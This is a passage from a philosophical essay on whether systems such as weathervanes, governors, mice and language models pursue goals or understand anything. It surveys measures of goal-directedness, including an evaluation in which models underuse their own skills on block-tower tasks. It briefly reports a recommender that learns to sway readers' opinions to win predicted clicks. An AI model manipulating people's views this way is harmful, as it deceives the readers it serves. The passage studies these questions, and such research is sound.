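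The same reason excludes the weathervane. Someone who says that it wants to face the wind can predict where it will come to rest, but not that each swing will be 57% of the one before, or that the vane will stick in a very light wind. They would also wrongly expect it to turn the other way if a peg blocked it. A physical explanation left out a general pattern in the stockbroker's case, but it leaves out none here, because the balance of turning forces explains why the vane reaches the same heading from so many starting points. Saying that the yacht wants to face the wind leads to wrong predictions whenever there is a cross-current, as does saying that the log wants to reach the sea whenever there is a dam.

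Heider and Simmel's film is a harder case for Dennett. A viewer who thinks that the large triangle wants to catch the disc will predict its next move far better than one who sees only geometry, and will describe the film much more briefly. The pattern is real, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard and had no wants. Dennett could answer that the pattern belongs to the people who planned the film, and that the prediction fails as soon as anything changes, because a finger held in front of the screen won't make the triangle go round it. This is a good answer, but it means that a description must predict what would happen if someone interfered, as well as one sequence of events.

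### Where the observer draws the boundary

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that an observer's choices matter even earlier, when the observer decides what counts as the system. Her argument starts from plasticity, a system's ability to reach one end state from many starting points. An observer who sees only the end state cannot work out where the system began. Suppose that a vane may start at any of 360 headings, measured to the nearest degree, and always ends facing the wind. Specifying the starting heading takes log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits, and the final heading contains none of that information. The entropy of the vane's heading, a measure of how many states are possible, has fallen.

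But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the system's starting state cannot disappear. In this case it must have left the system in swirls of air and heat. An observer who includes the air and tracks every molecule finds no loss of information. Samengo concludes that whether a system is goal-directed depends on where someone draws its boundary.

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. If we look only at the gas, it seems to have the goal of shrinking. With 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 100 bits of information about where they started. The demon's memory gains that information, so if we include the demon in the system, the entropy stays the same and the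 apparent goal vanishes. Samengo holds that only observers have knowledge, not the components of a system.

She does not think every such description is worth using. If the demon worked only on weekdays, the gas would spread out again every weekend, and someone who believed the gas wanted to shrink would make bad predictions. Like Dennett, she thinks ascribing a goal is useful only if it makes prediction easy enough to justify the errors.

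The answer can change with the boundary without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, whether a system's entropy falls is a fact once the system has been specified. A more serious difficulty is that Samengo treats any fall in entropy, however trivial, as enough to allow an observer to ascribe a goal. This raises the equilibrium problem again, because a marble that settles in a bowl also ends up in a position that doesn't depend on where it started.

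The view that goals exist only because observers ascribe them may also lead to a regress. Samengo holds that looking for goals is itself a goal-directed activity. If so, the observer's own goal would need another observer to ascribe it, and so on. She points out that the self is both the observer and the thing observed, but this would stop the regress only if someone could ascribe a goal to himself without already having one.

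### A steam governor that makes inferences

The engine governor that Nagel discussed has become a favourite example in arguments about minds. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a system can control something well without representing or computing anything. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can still describe the governor as making inferences. They used active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce the difference between what it senses and what it predicts.

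Near its normal running speed, the engine approximately obeys this equation:

dω/dt = −(k/I)·sin ψ₀·(ψ − ψ₀)

Here ω is the engine's speed, ψ is the angle of the arms, ψ₀ is the angle at which the engine runs steadily, k relates the height of the arms to the turning force on the engine, and I is the flywheel's resistance to a change of speed. Baltieri and colleagues then treated the governor as an agent that reads the angle ψ and predicts that it will be ψ₀. They assumed that its prediction settles much faster than its actions. Apart from a constant, the quantity that the agent tries to reduce is then

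F = ½·π·(ψ − ψ₀)²

where π is the agent's confidence in its reading. If s is the amount by which a unit of action a changes the reading, the action that reduces F most directly follows the rule

da/dt = −s·π·(ψ − ψ₀)

Setting s to sin ψ₀ and π to k/I gives the engine's equation again. So we can describe an iron governor as sensing, predicting and correcting its errors, and this description gives the correct motion.

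This interpretation reveals little about the governor, as the choice of π shows. A heavier flywheel makes I larger and π smaller, so we would have to say that the governor trusts its reading less, but nothing in the arms or the valve corresponds to trust. Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the predictive model inside the governor, because the model belongs to the scientist who describes the governor. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

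A weathervane with thick grease in its bearing can be described in the same way. If c is the grease's drag per unit of turning speed, the vane obeys dθ/dt = −(N/c)·θ. We could say that it predicts a misalignment of zero and has confidence N/c in its reading. Doubling the wind speed would then quadruple the vane's confidence, because it quadruples N.

The governor therefore shows that successfully describing a system in terms of inference is not evidence that the system infers anything, but it does not show that brains never do. Baltieri and colleagues are right to ask for more than behaviour consistent with a predictive model, which for the brain means evidence about what goes on inside it.

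### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They are concerned mainly with artificial systems, but their main example is a mouse that finds cheese in a maze. Does the mouse want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it still go there if it could not eat the cheese until tomorrow? Okasha noticed the same difficulty, and it can continue indefinitely because we can always add another condition to the description of a goal.

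Examining the mouse's internal mechanisms may not reveal its goal either. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might be aware only of looking for something yellow, although it is actually looking for cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the point about mechanisms with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from the numbers inside it. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that such networks do not directly encode goals, and that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished within them.

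This is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. The failure of one kind of program to interpret the numbers does not show that they contain no information, and sorting points into two groups is a doubtful example of a goal. An easier way to find out what a network has learned is to give it new examples from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. This would presumably identify the task in most cases.

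The argument about cheese is stronger, but interfering with the system can still narrow down the possible goals. Adams and Dickinson spoiled one food and not the other, and showed that their rats were pressing for a particular food rather than for food in general. No finite series of tests can rule out every alternative description of a goal, but the same is true of any scientific hypothesis. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend simulations in which researchers vary the constraints on a system and watch for features such as persistence. That advice makes sense only if researchers can learn about the system from the results, as well as about the people watching it.

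### What no description alters

A realist about goals can accept that observers choose how to describe a system but argue that their choice does not change how the system responds to interference. A weathervane blocked by a peg will not go around it just because someone calls the vane an agent. A jet of air on a wind turbine's sensor will turn the turbine away from the wind whether the technician calls the sensor's state a belief, a reading or a voltage.

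*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had two sensors, two motors and at most four elements in between. After 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures that never made a mistake. In some, signals ran only forwards, from sensors to motors, but in 6 of the 13 populations some elements also fed back into each other. An observer could not have told the two kinds apart by scoring their catches alone.

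Albantakis compares creatures with and without feedback by considering which elements change when others are set to each possible state. In one creature with feedback, the two middle elements affect each other, while one without feedback has only what she calls a cascade of switches. She argues that the two connected elements form a unit whose boundary doesn't depend on an observer, and that goals can matter to a system itself only if it contains such a unit.

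The first part of this is convincing, since the connections exist and can be found. The second depends on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Two switches wired to each other would form such a unit, and it is hard to see why anything should matter to them. So interventions can establish what causes what inside a system, but people may still disagree about which of those causal structures counts as a goal.

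Even when all the causes are known, the observer must also choose what to count as part of the system. Suppose a yacht's anchor begins to drag at night while the crew are asleep on board. If "the yacht" means the hull and its cable, it will drift until something stops it. If "the yacht" also includes the crew and an alarm that wakes them, it will probably start its engine and return to its place. Both predictions can be true of the same boat on the same night, and no experiment will decide which system a harbour master should mean when he asks whether the yacht is trying to stay in place.

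## Measurement: scoring goal-directedness

The harbour master might hope for a test that scores how goal-directed the yacht is. An obvious approach is to look for a goal that fits what the yacht does. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe a goal by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. A system that pursues the goal acts to make this number as high as possible.

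Every behaviour maximises some utility function. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) attributes this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who noted that we can always choose a function that equals 1 for exactly what happened and 0 for everything else. A log that circles in an eddy for six minutes, bumps into a rock and strands on a gravel bar gets the maximum score under such a function. So does a yacht that drags its anchor and hits the quay, under a different one. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the system is goal-directed.

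A goal tailored to fit one record of behaviour is no simpler than the behaviour it is meant to explain. If someone notes a vane's heading once a minute for an hour, to the nearest of eight compass points, each entry takes 3 bits and the whole record takes 180. A function that rewards only this record has to specify it, which also takes about 180 bits. "Facing the wind" is a far shorter description, and it accounts for the whole record if the wind's direction during that hour is known.

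One response is therefore to count only goals that explain behaviour better than a mechanism does. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour more easily explained by its effects than by its cause. Shah would also leave out goals that concern only the system's own output, such as choosing actions that begin with the letter A. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that any useful restriction will depend on what people consider relevant, and that we should admit this.

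### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between goal and mechanism into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Both descriptions may fit the same object, so they work out which is more probable given its behaviour:

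P(agent | behaviour) = M_g/(M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, taken together, and M_d is its probability under the device hypotheses. The formula assumes even prior odds between the two groups. Within a group, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe can have a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

Suppose that "it turns the way the air pushes it" takes 10 bits to describe and "it chooses its movements so as to face the wind" takes 25, and that both predict every heading of a weathervane equally well. If no other hypothesis matters, the predictions cancel and only the prior weights remain:

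2⁻¹⁰/2⁻²⁵ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768

The odds are 32,768 to 1 that the vane is a device, and watching it for another year won't change them if both hypotheses keep predicting the same behaviour. Bringing the odds back to even would take about fifteen independent observations, each twice as probable if the vane is an agent as if it is a device. A test with a peg on the roof could raise the odds further. If the vane has a 99% chance of staying against the peg as a device and a 1% chance as an agent, seeing it stay there once would raise them to more than 3 million to 1.

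The figures of 10 and 25 bits are invented, which is a weakness of the method. The length of a description depends on the language, and in a language with a short word for "seeks", the goal hypothesis might be shorter. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". It is hard to see why a vane should be 32,768 times easier to classify. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

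The method was tested on a triangle moving around a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was in the next square. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some proportion of wrong moves.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
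|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | device | 12 to 1 |

These results mostly agree with common sense, but the triangle that wandered got much higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. The wandering triangle's balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy success was unlikely to be an accident. The odds therefore measure how much evidence there is for a goal, not how strongly the system pursues one.

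The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One triangle set off towards a balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. When the agent hypotheses allowed only one goal per journey, a device explained this path better than an agent did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals during a journey, the result favoured an agent by a factor of hundreds of trillions.

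### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a mechanism. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we assume that it chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, the score in bits is the average of

log₂ p − log₂(1/n)

where p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system took. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

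A system can pursue a goal badly, so the prediction has to allow for incompetence. MacDermott and colleagues consider policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. For each achievable level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, and then use whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to that move and 0.2 to the other, and the score is

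0.8·log₂ 0.8 + 0.2·log₂ 0.2 + log₂ 2 ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes the wrong way also scores 1 bit, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They gave the scores in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. An agent that made 10% of its moves at random scored 2.4 for the goal the programmers had set, and one that made half of them at random scored 0.2. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target. A perfect agent's score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. But when a neural network searched for the goal that fitted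 best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching only those.

Now suppose that a weathervane always faces the wind, and that we treat its heading as a decision among eight options. A random choice would be right one time in eight, and the goal of facing the wind predicts the heading with certainty. The vane scores

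log₂ 1 − log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

This is the highest possible score for eight options, and three times that of the mouse that never misses its cheese. Measuring the heading to the nearest degree raises the vane's score to 8.5 bits without changing its behaviour. A marble that always comes to rest at the lowest of eight marked points in its bowl also scores 3 bits, which brings back the equilibrium problem. A vane with a bent tail that always settles 45° to the right of the wind scores 3 bits too, if the goal is to face 45° to the right of the wind. If the goal is to face the wind, the bent vane scores 0.19 bits because it always misses.

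Most of the vane's score comes from our treating its heading as a choice. The measure scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices, but someone first has to specify which of the things that happen to the system are choices. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. This is Shah's problem again, and they avoid it by allowing only goals about something other than the system's actions. This works well for the mouse, since stepping to the right and getting cheese are separate events, and someone could move the cheese. It works less well for the vane, because its heading is barely separate from its facing the wind.

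We could choose a more distant outcome, such as whether the farmer gets his hay in dry. If he relies on the vane and any wrong heading would ruin the hay, the vane still scores 3 bits. It scores 0 if he never looks at it, even though it turns the same way.

The log scores lower than the vane. If both sides of a rock lead to the sea, the side on which the log passes makes no difference, and a system scores nothing for an outcome it does not affect. If one side led to a dam and the current always took the log down the other, the log would score 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high, so the log can never score higher for reaching the sea than for reaching the estuary on the way there.

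Rajcic and Søgaard object to the measure using the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Because random movement gets it there as well as any other, the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that is wandering. They are right, but a score of 0 does not necessarily mean that the mouse has no goal. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, which may be lacking even when a goal is present. A more serious difficulty is that the measure treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment. When Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that competes for the cheese and watches the first, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

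### Reversing the effect of an action

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Because it stops the water perfectly, a method based only on results may class it as an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this rock as an objection to Orseau's method in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently, and the rock would not have adjusted if the pipe had been wider.

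Their own example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that tries to go right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go right would succeed only 30% of the time, and trying to go left 70%. A mouse that was after the cheese and had learned about the ice would start trying to go left.

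Kenton and colleagues add a check that the system changes its policy because of the consequences of its actions. If the mouse's steps no longer took it anywhere, it should stop adjusting them to the position of the cheese. They prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind identify every decision in a system and the outcomes each decision serves. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available policy, which real mice don't always do.

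To apply the definition to a weathervane, we have to make turning towards the wind move the pointer further from it. Suppose someone mounts the vane in a small wind tunnel, and a motor turns the tunnel in the same direction as the vane but twice as far. If the wind is 10° clockwise of the pointer and the vane turns 10° clockwise, the wind moves 20° clockwise and the gap grows to 20°. Hershberger's chicks faced the same problem with their retreating bowl. A person holding the pointer would soon learn to turn it the other way, but the vane keeps turning the way the air pushes it until it points directly away from the wind, where it stays.

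So the vane is not an agent on this definition. Neither is the wind turbine, which would also turn the wrong way indefinitely if an electrician reversed the wires to its motors. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. Similarly, a blacksmith who knew about the rotating tunnel would have put the tail in front of the pivot. Including the designers comes close to Wright's account of function, and it separates the two logs in the same way, since the timber company would stop using a river that no longer led to its mill.

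The same reasoning can show which effects of a computer system are goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends articles and learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the reader. An earlier proposal had used such a model instead of real clicks so that the program would have no incentive to manipulate readers' opinions. But if the model comes from records of past readers, a change in how articles affect opinions will change the predicted clicks, and the program will learn to recommend different articles. By the test of adaptation, it therefore influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

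The definition is less clear about what a policy is. If the vane's policy is a rule about which way to turn, the rotating tunnel does not change it. But if the policy assigns a heading to each wind direction, the tunnel reverses it, from facing the wind to facing away. Few people would call this adaptation, since the vane does worse at its supposed goal, but the verdict still depends on how we describe the vane. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the method requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. They show that it finds an agent in a diagram of their mouse with these labels but not in one without them.

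### Ending up in the same place

In 2020 Alex Flint, whom Kenton and colleagues quote, proposed the much broader idea of an "optimising system", which is anything that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". This is closer to persistence than to adaptation, because it concerns where a system ends up, not whether the system would act differently if its actions had other effects. The vane and the wind form an optimising system, and so do the marble and its bowl.

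Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't say which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested looking for a part that can redirect the whole system towards a new target, but they reply that changing almost anything will change the outcome. This is true of the weathervane, which someone could redirect by bending the tail, tilting the post under a heavy vane, or building a wall upwind.

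| Test | Weathervane | Thermostat | Fallen log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an agent a better explanation than a device? | no, on the assumed weights | borderline | probably not |
| How much better than chance does the goal predict it? | 3 bits, with eight headings | up to 1 bit, for a switch that is on or off | 0, if every route leads to the sea |
| Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | only together with its maker | only together with its designers | no |
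| Does it move predictably to a few end states? | yes, with the wind | yes, with the heater and the room | yes, with the river, if nothing blocks it |

These tests rank the three objects so differently that they can hardly all be measuring the same property. Only the test of adaptation requires the tester to change how a system's actions affect the world. It is also the hardest to carry out, because a system that has not yet detected the change will look like one that cannot adapt.

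### Language models and towers of blocks

Large language models, which are programs trained to produce text, can follow instructions to carry out a task. They may fail at it because they are not able to do it or because they do not fully apply the abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations with the formula

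GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if those capabilities are poor.

The experiments used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average and the tallest pair makes one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's skill at measuring would let it average 16.8 cm, but it averages 16.2 cm. Its score is its gain over a random pair divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

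To find R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that used all of them fully. They ran each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
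| Plan and execute | build the two towers too, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia |
| Combined | do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, and none clearly reached it on information gathering or the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor pair of towers from the single readings.

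The score clearly differs from success. No model completed the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on it, because they built as well in the larger task as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower. Long conversations can also make models perform worse. To check for this effect, the team led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves.

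Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The team compared the score with two simpler tests of persistence. In one, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and the model could start again or give up. In the other, the team counted how many times a model measured a single block before answering. Both tests gave a similar ranking, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same request, which made them look very determined. As with the digger wasp, counting repetitions is not enough to distinguish this from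 real persistence.

All the tasks involved blocks, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained some models to answer briefly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such a model to an animal that balances a task against the need to save energy.

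A weathervane scores a perfect 1 on this measure because it faces the wind as well as it can, so R equals R*. A rusty vane that often sticks also scores 1, because sticking lowers R and R* equally. For a stone that cannot move, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The formula is informative only about systems that can do less than their best, and it does not test whether a system can.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. The researchers first tested the agent's capabilities, then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. It performed well when the changes left a task equally difficult, and when a goal was only a step towards another goal. It did worse as tasks became harder, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected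 its behaviour.

The same researchers used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned about its task. Finding that information does not by itself show that the model uses it, just as a sailor can read the tide from an anchored yacht's heading even though the yacht does not use that heading. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by altering it inside the model and checking whether the model then heads for a different goal, much as the technician did by blowing air on the turbine's sensor.

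## Understanding: what it requires beyond pursuing a goal

Control and understanding can each occur without the other. A wind turbine's controller acts on information about the wind, so a false reading from its sensor can turn the turbine the wrong way. But the controller uses the reading only to turn the housing, which doesn't show that it understands wind. A sailor in hospital with a broken leg isn't steering anything, yet she still understands wind. She can explain why gusts are fiercer on one side of a headland, or what would happen to a yacht with a mast twice as tall.

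Skill is also different from understanding, and a person can have either without the other. To turn right, a cyclist first steers briefly to the left, which tips the bicycle to the right. Most people who ride well don't know that they do this. If someone alters a bicycle so that the wheel turns left when the handlebars turn right, an experienced rider will fall off almost at once, even if she can explain exactly what the alteration does.

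### What understanding is

Understanding also differs from knowing a fact. Suppose someone reads in a reliable book that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows why the tides rise and fall, but she may not be able to explain why most coasts have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Duncan Pritchard argues that such a person would keep asking questions until she saw how the cause produces the effect.

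Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt explain the difference by what a person who understands can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls a similar ability "cognitive control". Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. On Hills's account, that person understands this only if they can work with the connection between the two claims, for instance by drawing further conclusions from it.

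Stephen Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the objects of understanding are causal relationships themselves, or more broadly the relationships that determine what is possible and what must happen, rather than propositions. He has since compared a person's grasp of these relationships to a map with moving parts. To use the map, the person has to anticipate whether and how changing the value at one point will change the values at others. Jonathan Kvanvig puts more weight on how pieces of information fit together in the person's mind.

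Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes a special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, since someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green. The two sides disagree about how far understanding differs from knowledge, but both accept that understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another that can be applied correctly in new and altered cases.

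A visitor who has learned that anchored boats face the tide can predict a yacht's heading on a calm day, but will get it wrong in a strong crosswind. Someone who understands how wind and current together set the heading can predict that the bow will turn towards the current if the wind drops, and that the stern will face the current if the crew move the anchor cable to the stern.

Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. De Regt argues that the feeling and the understanding can each occur without the other. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, many people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. It is less clear whether understanding requires the ability to explain. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, while Grimm allows that one can understand something without being able to put it into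 words. Grimm's view seems the better starting point, because Zagzebski's would exclude animals and infants before anyone had tested them.

### The argument from mechanism

A weathervane only responds mechanically, so it doesn't understand the wind. People often apply the same reasoning to computers.

1. Everything the system does results from mechanical processes.
2. If everything a system does results from mechanical processes, it understands nothing.
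3. So the system understands nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but their truth depends on what "mechanical" means. If it means "physical", the argument fails for the same reason as the claim that mechanism rules out purpose. Brains are physical too, as far as anyone can tell, so the second premise would imply that nobody has ever understood anything. A defender could reply that human understanding happens in a non-physical mind. That would rescue the argument, but it is a much larger claim, and weathervanes and computers provide no evidence for it.

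The Oxford English Dictionary also gives "mechanical" the sense "acting or performed without thought", and an American dictionary of 1958 described machines as unintelligent by definition (Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). In this sense the second premise is close to a truism, but anyone who asserts the first has already assumed that the system doesn't think, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. The argument seems persuasive because it is easy to accept the first premise in the physical sense and the second in the sense of "without thought".

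A better version names the mechanism.

1. Everything the system does results from a mechanism of kind K.
2. No mechanism of kind K can support understanding.
3. So the system understands nothing.

This version threatens human understanding only if brains are of kind K. For the vane, K could be rigid bodies whose motion depends only on their heading, their rate of turning and the forces on them now, whatever winds have blown on them before. To understand wind, a thing would need some state that could stand for a wind that isn't blowing, or for what wind does to waves. The vane has no such state, because the wind that is blowing turns its only moving part. The second premise is therefore well supported, and the argument succeeds.

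K is much harder to fill in for a complex system. "It only moves electric charge about" won't do, because nerve cells also work by moving charge. Showing that a system works differently from us isn't enough either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent, and he is surely right.

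One way to establish the second premise is to prove that mechanisms of kind K can't do something that understanding requires, as with the weathervane. Another is to describe a mechanism that produces all the right behaviour without understanding. Block observes elsewhere that the same motions can be throwing or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. Four well-known cases, one of them real, show outward success without what normally produces it.

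### Putnam's ant

In *Brains in a vat* (2012), a chapter first published in 1981, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam describes an ant crawling on sand whose track happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, Putnam's principle is that a word refers to a thing only if the two have an appropriate causal connection.

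The example now often comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, which opens with the ant, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. People who say "It's raining", for example, have usually felt rain.

But Churchill affected what language models write about him, through the people who met him, the books they wrote and the use of those books in training, whereas he had no effect on the ant's track. Most people alive today have no closer connection with him than language models do. If a chain of other people's words lets a schoolchild refer to Churchill, a defender of language models can fairly ask why it doesn't let a language model do so too. Chen could answer that the child has met other people, and has seen and touched many of the things those words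 describe. This is a real difference, but it concerns experience in general and has little to do with the ant.

A causal connection is far from enough for understanding. A camera pointed at Churchill has an excellent causal connection to him, as a weathervane does to the wind, but neither understands anything. The ant whose track looks like Churchill shows that a resemblance can be an accident. Such an accident is easy to expose, because nobody would expect the ant's next track to be another picture of him.

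### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse in Berlin, answered questions correctly far too often to be doing so by chance. In 1904 he seemed able to read, count, add, recall dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord, mostly by tapping out the answer with his right forefoot. His owner, Mr von Osten, had taught him and sincerely believed in his abilities. Observers who suspected a signal proposed explanations ranging from smell to rays from the brain.

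In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both.

| Task | Right answers when the questioner knew the answer | Right answers when the questioner did not |
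|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans also got 4 of 14 questions about the calendar right, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those four answers.

Pfungst then looked for the signal. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood beside him, sometimes in view and sometimes not. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. In another 11 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had managed to look, and he counted these separately. With the smaller blinders that von Osten preferred, more than a third of the trials were doubtful. Anyone who counted those as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans didn't need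 to see the questioner.

Pfungst watched von Osten and found that questioners bent their heads slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Questioners made both movements without knowing it. People who watched Pfungst work with the horse never noticed the movements unless they already knew about them. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making the movements on purpose, and he could make Hans fail by suppressing them.

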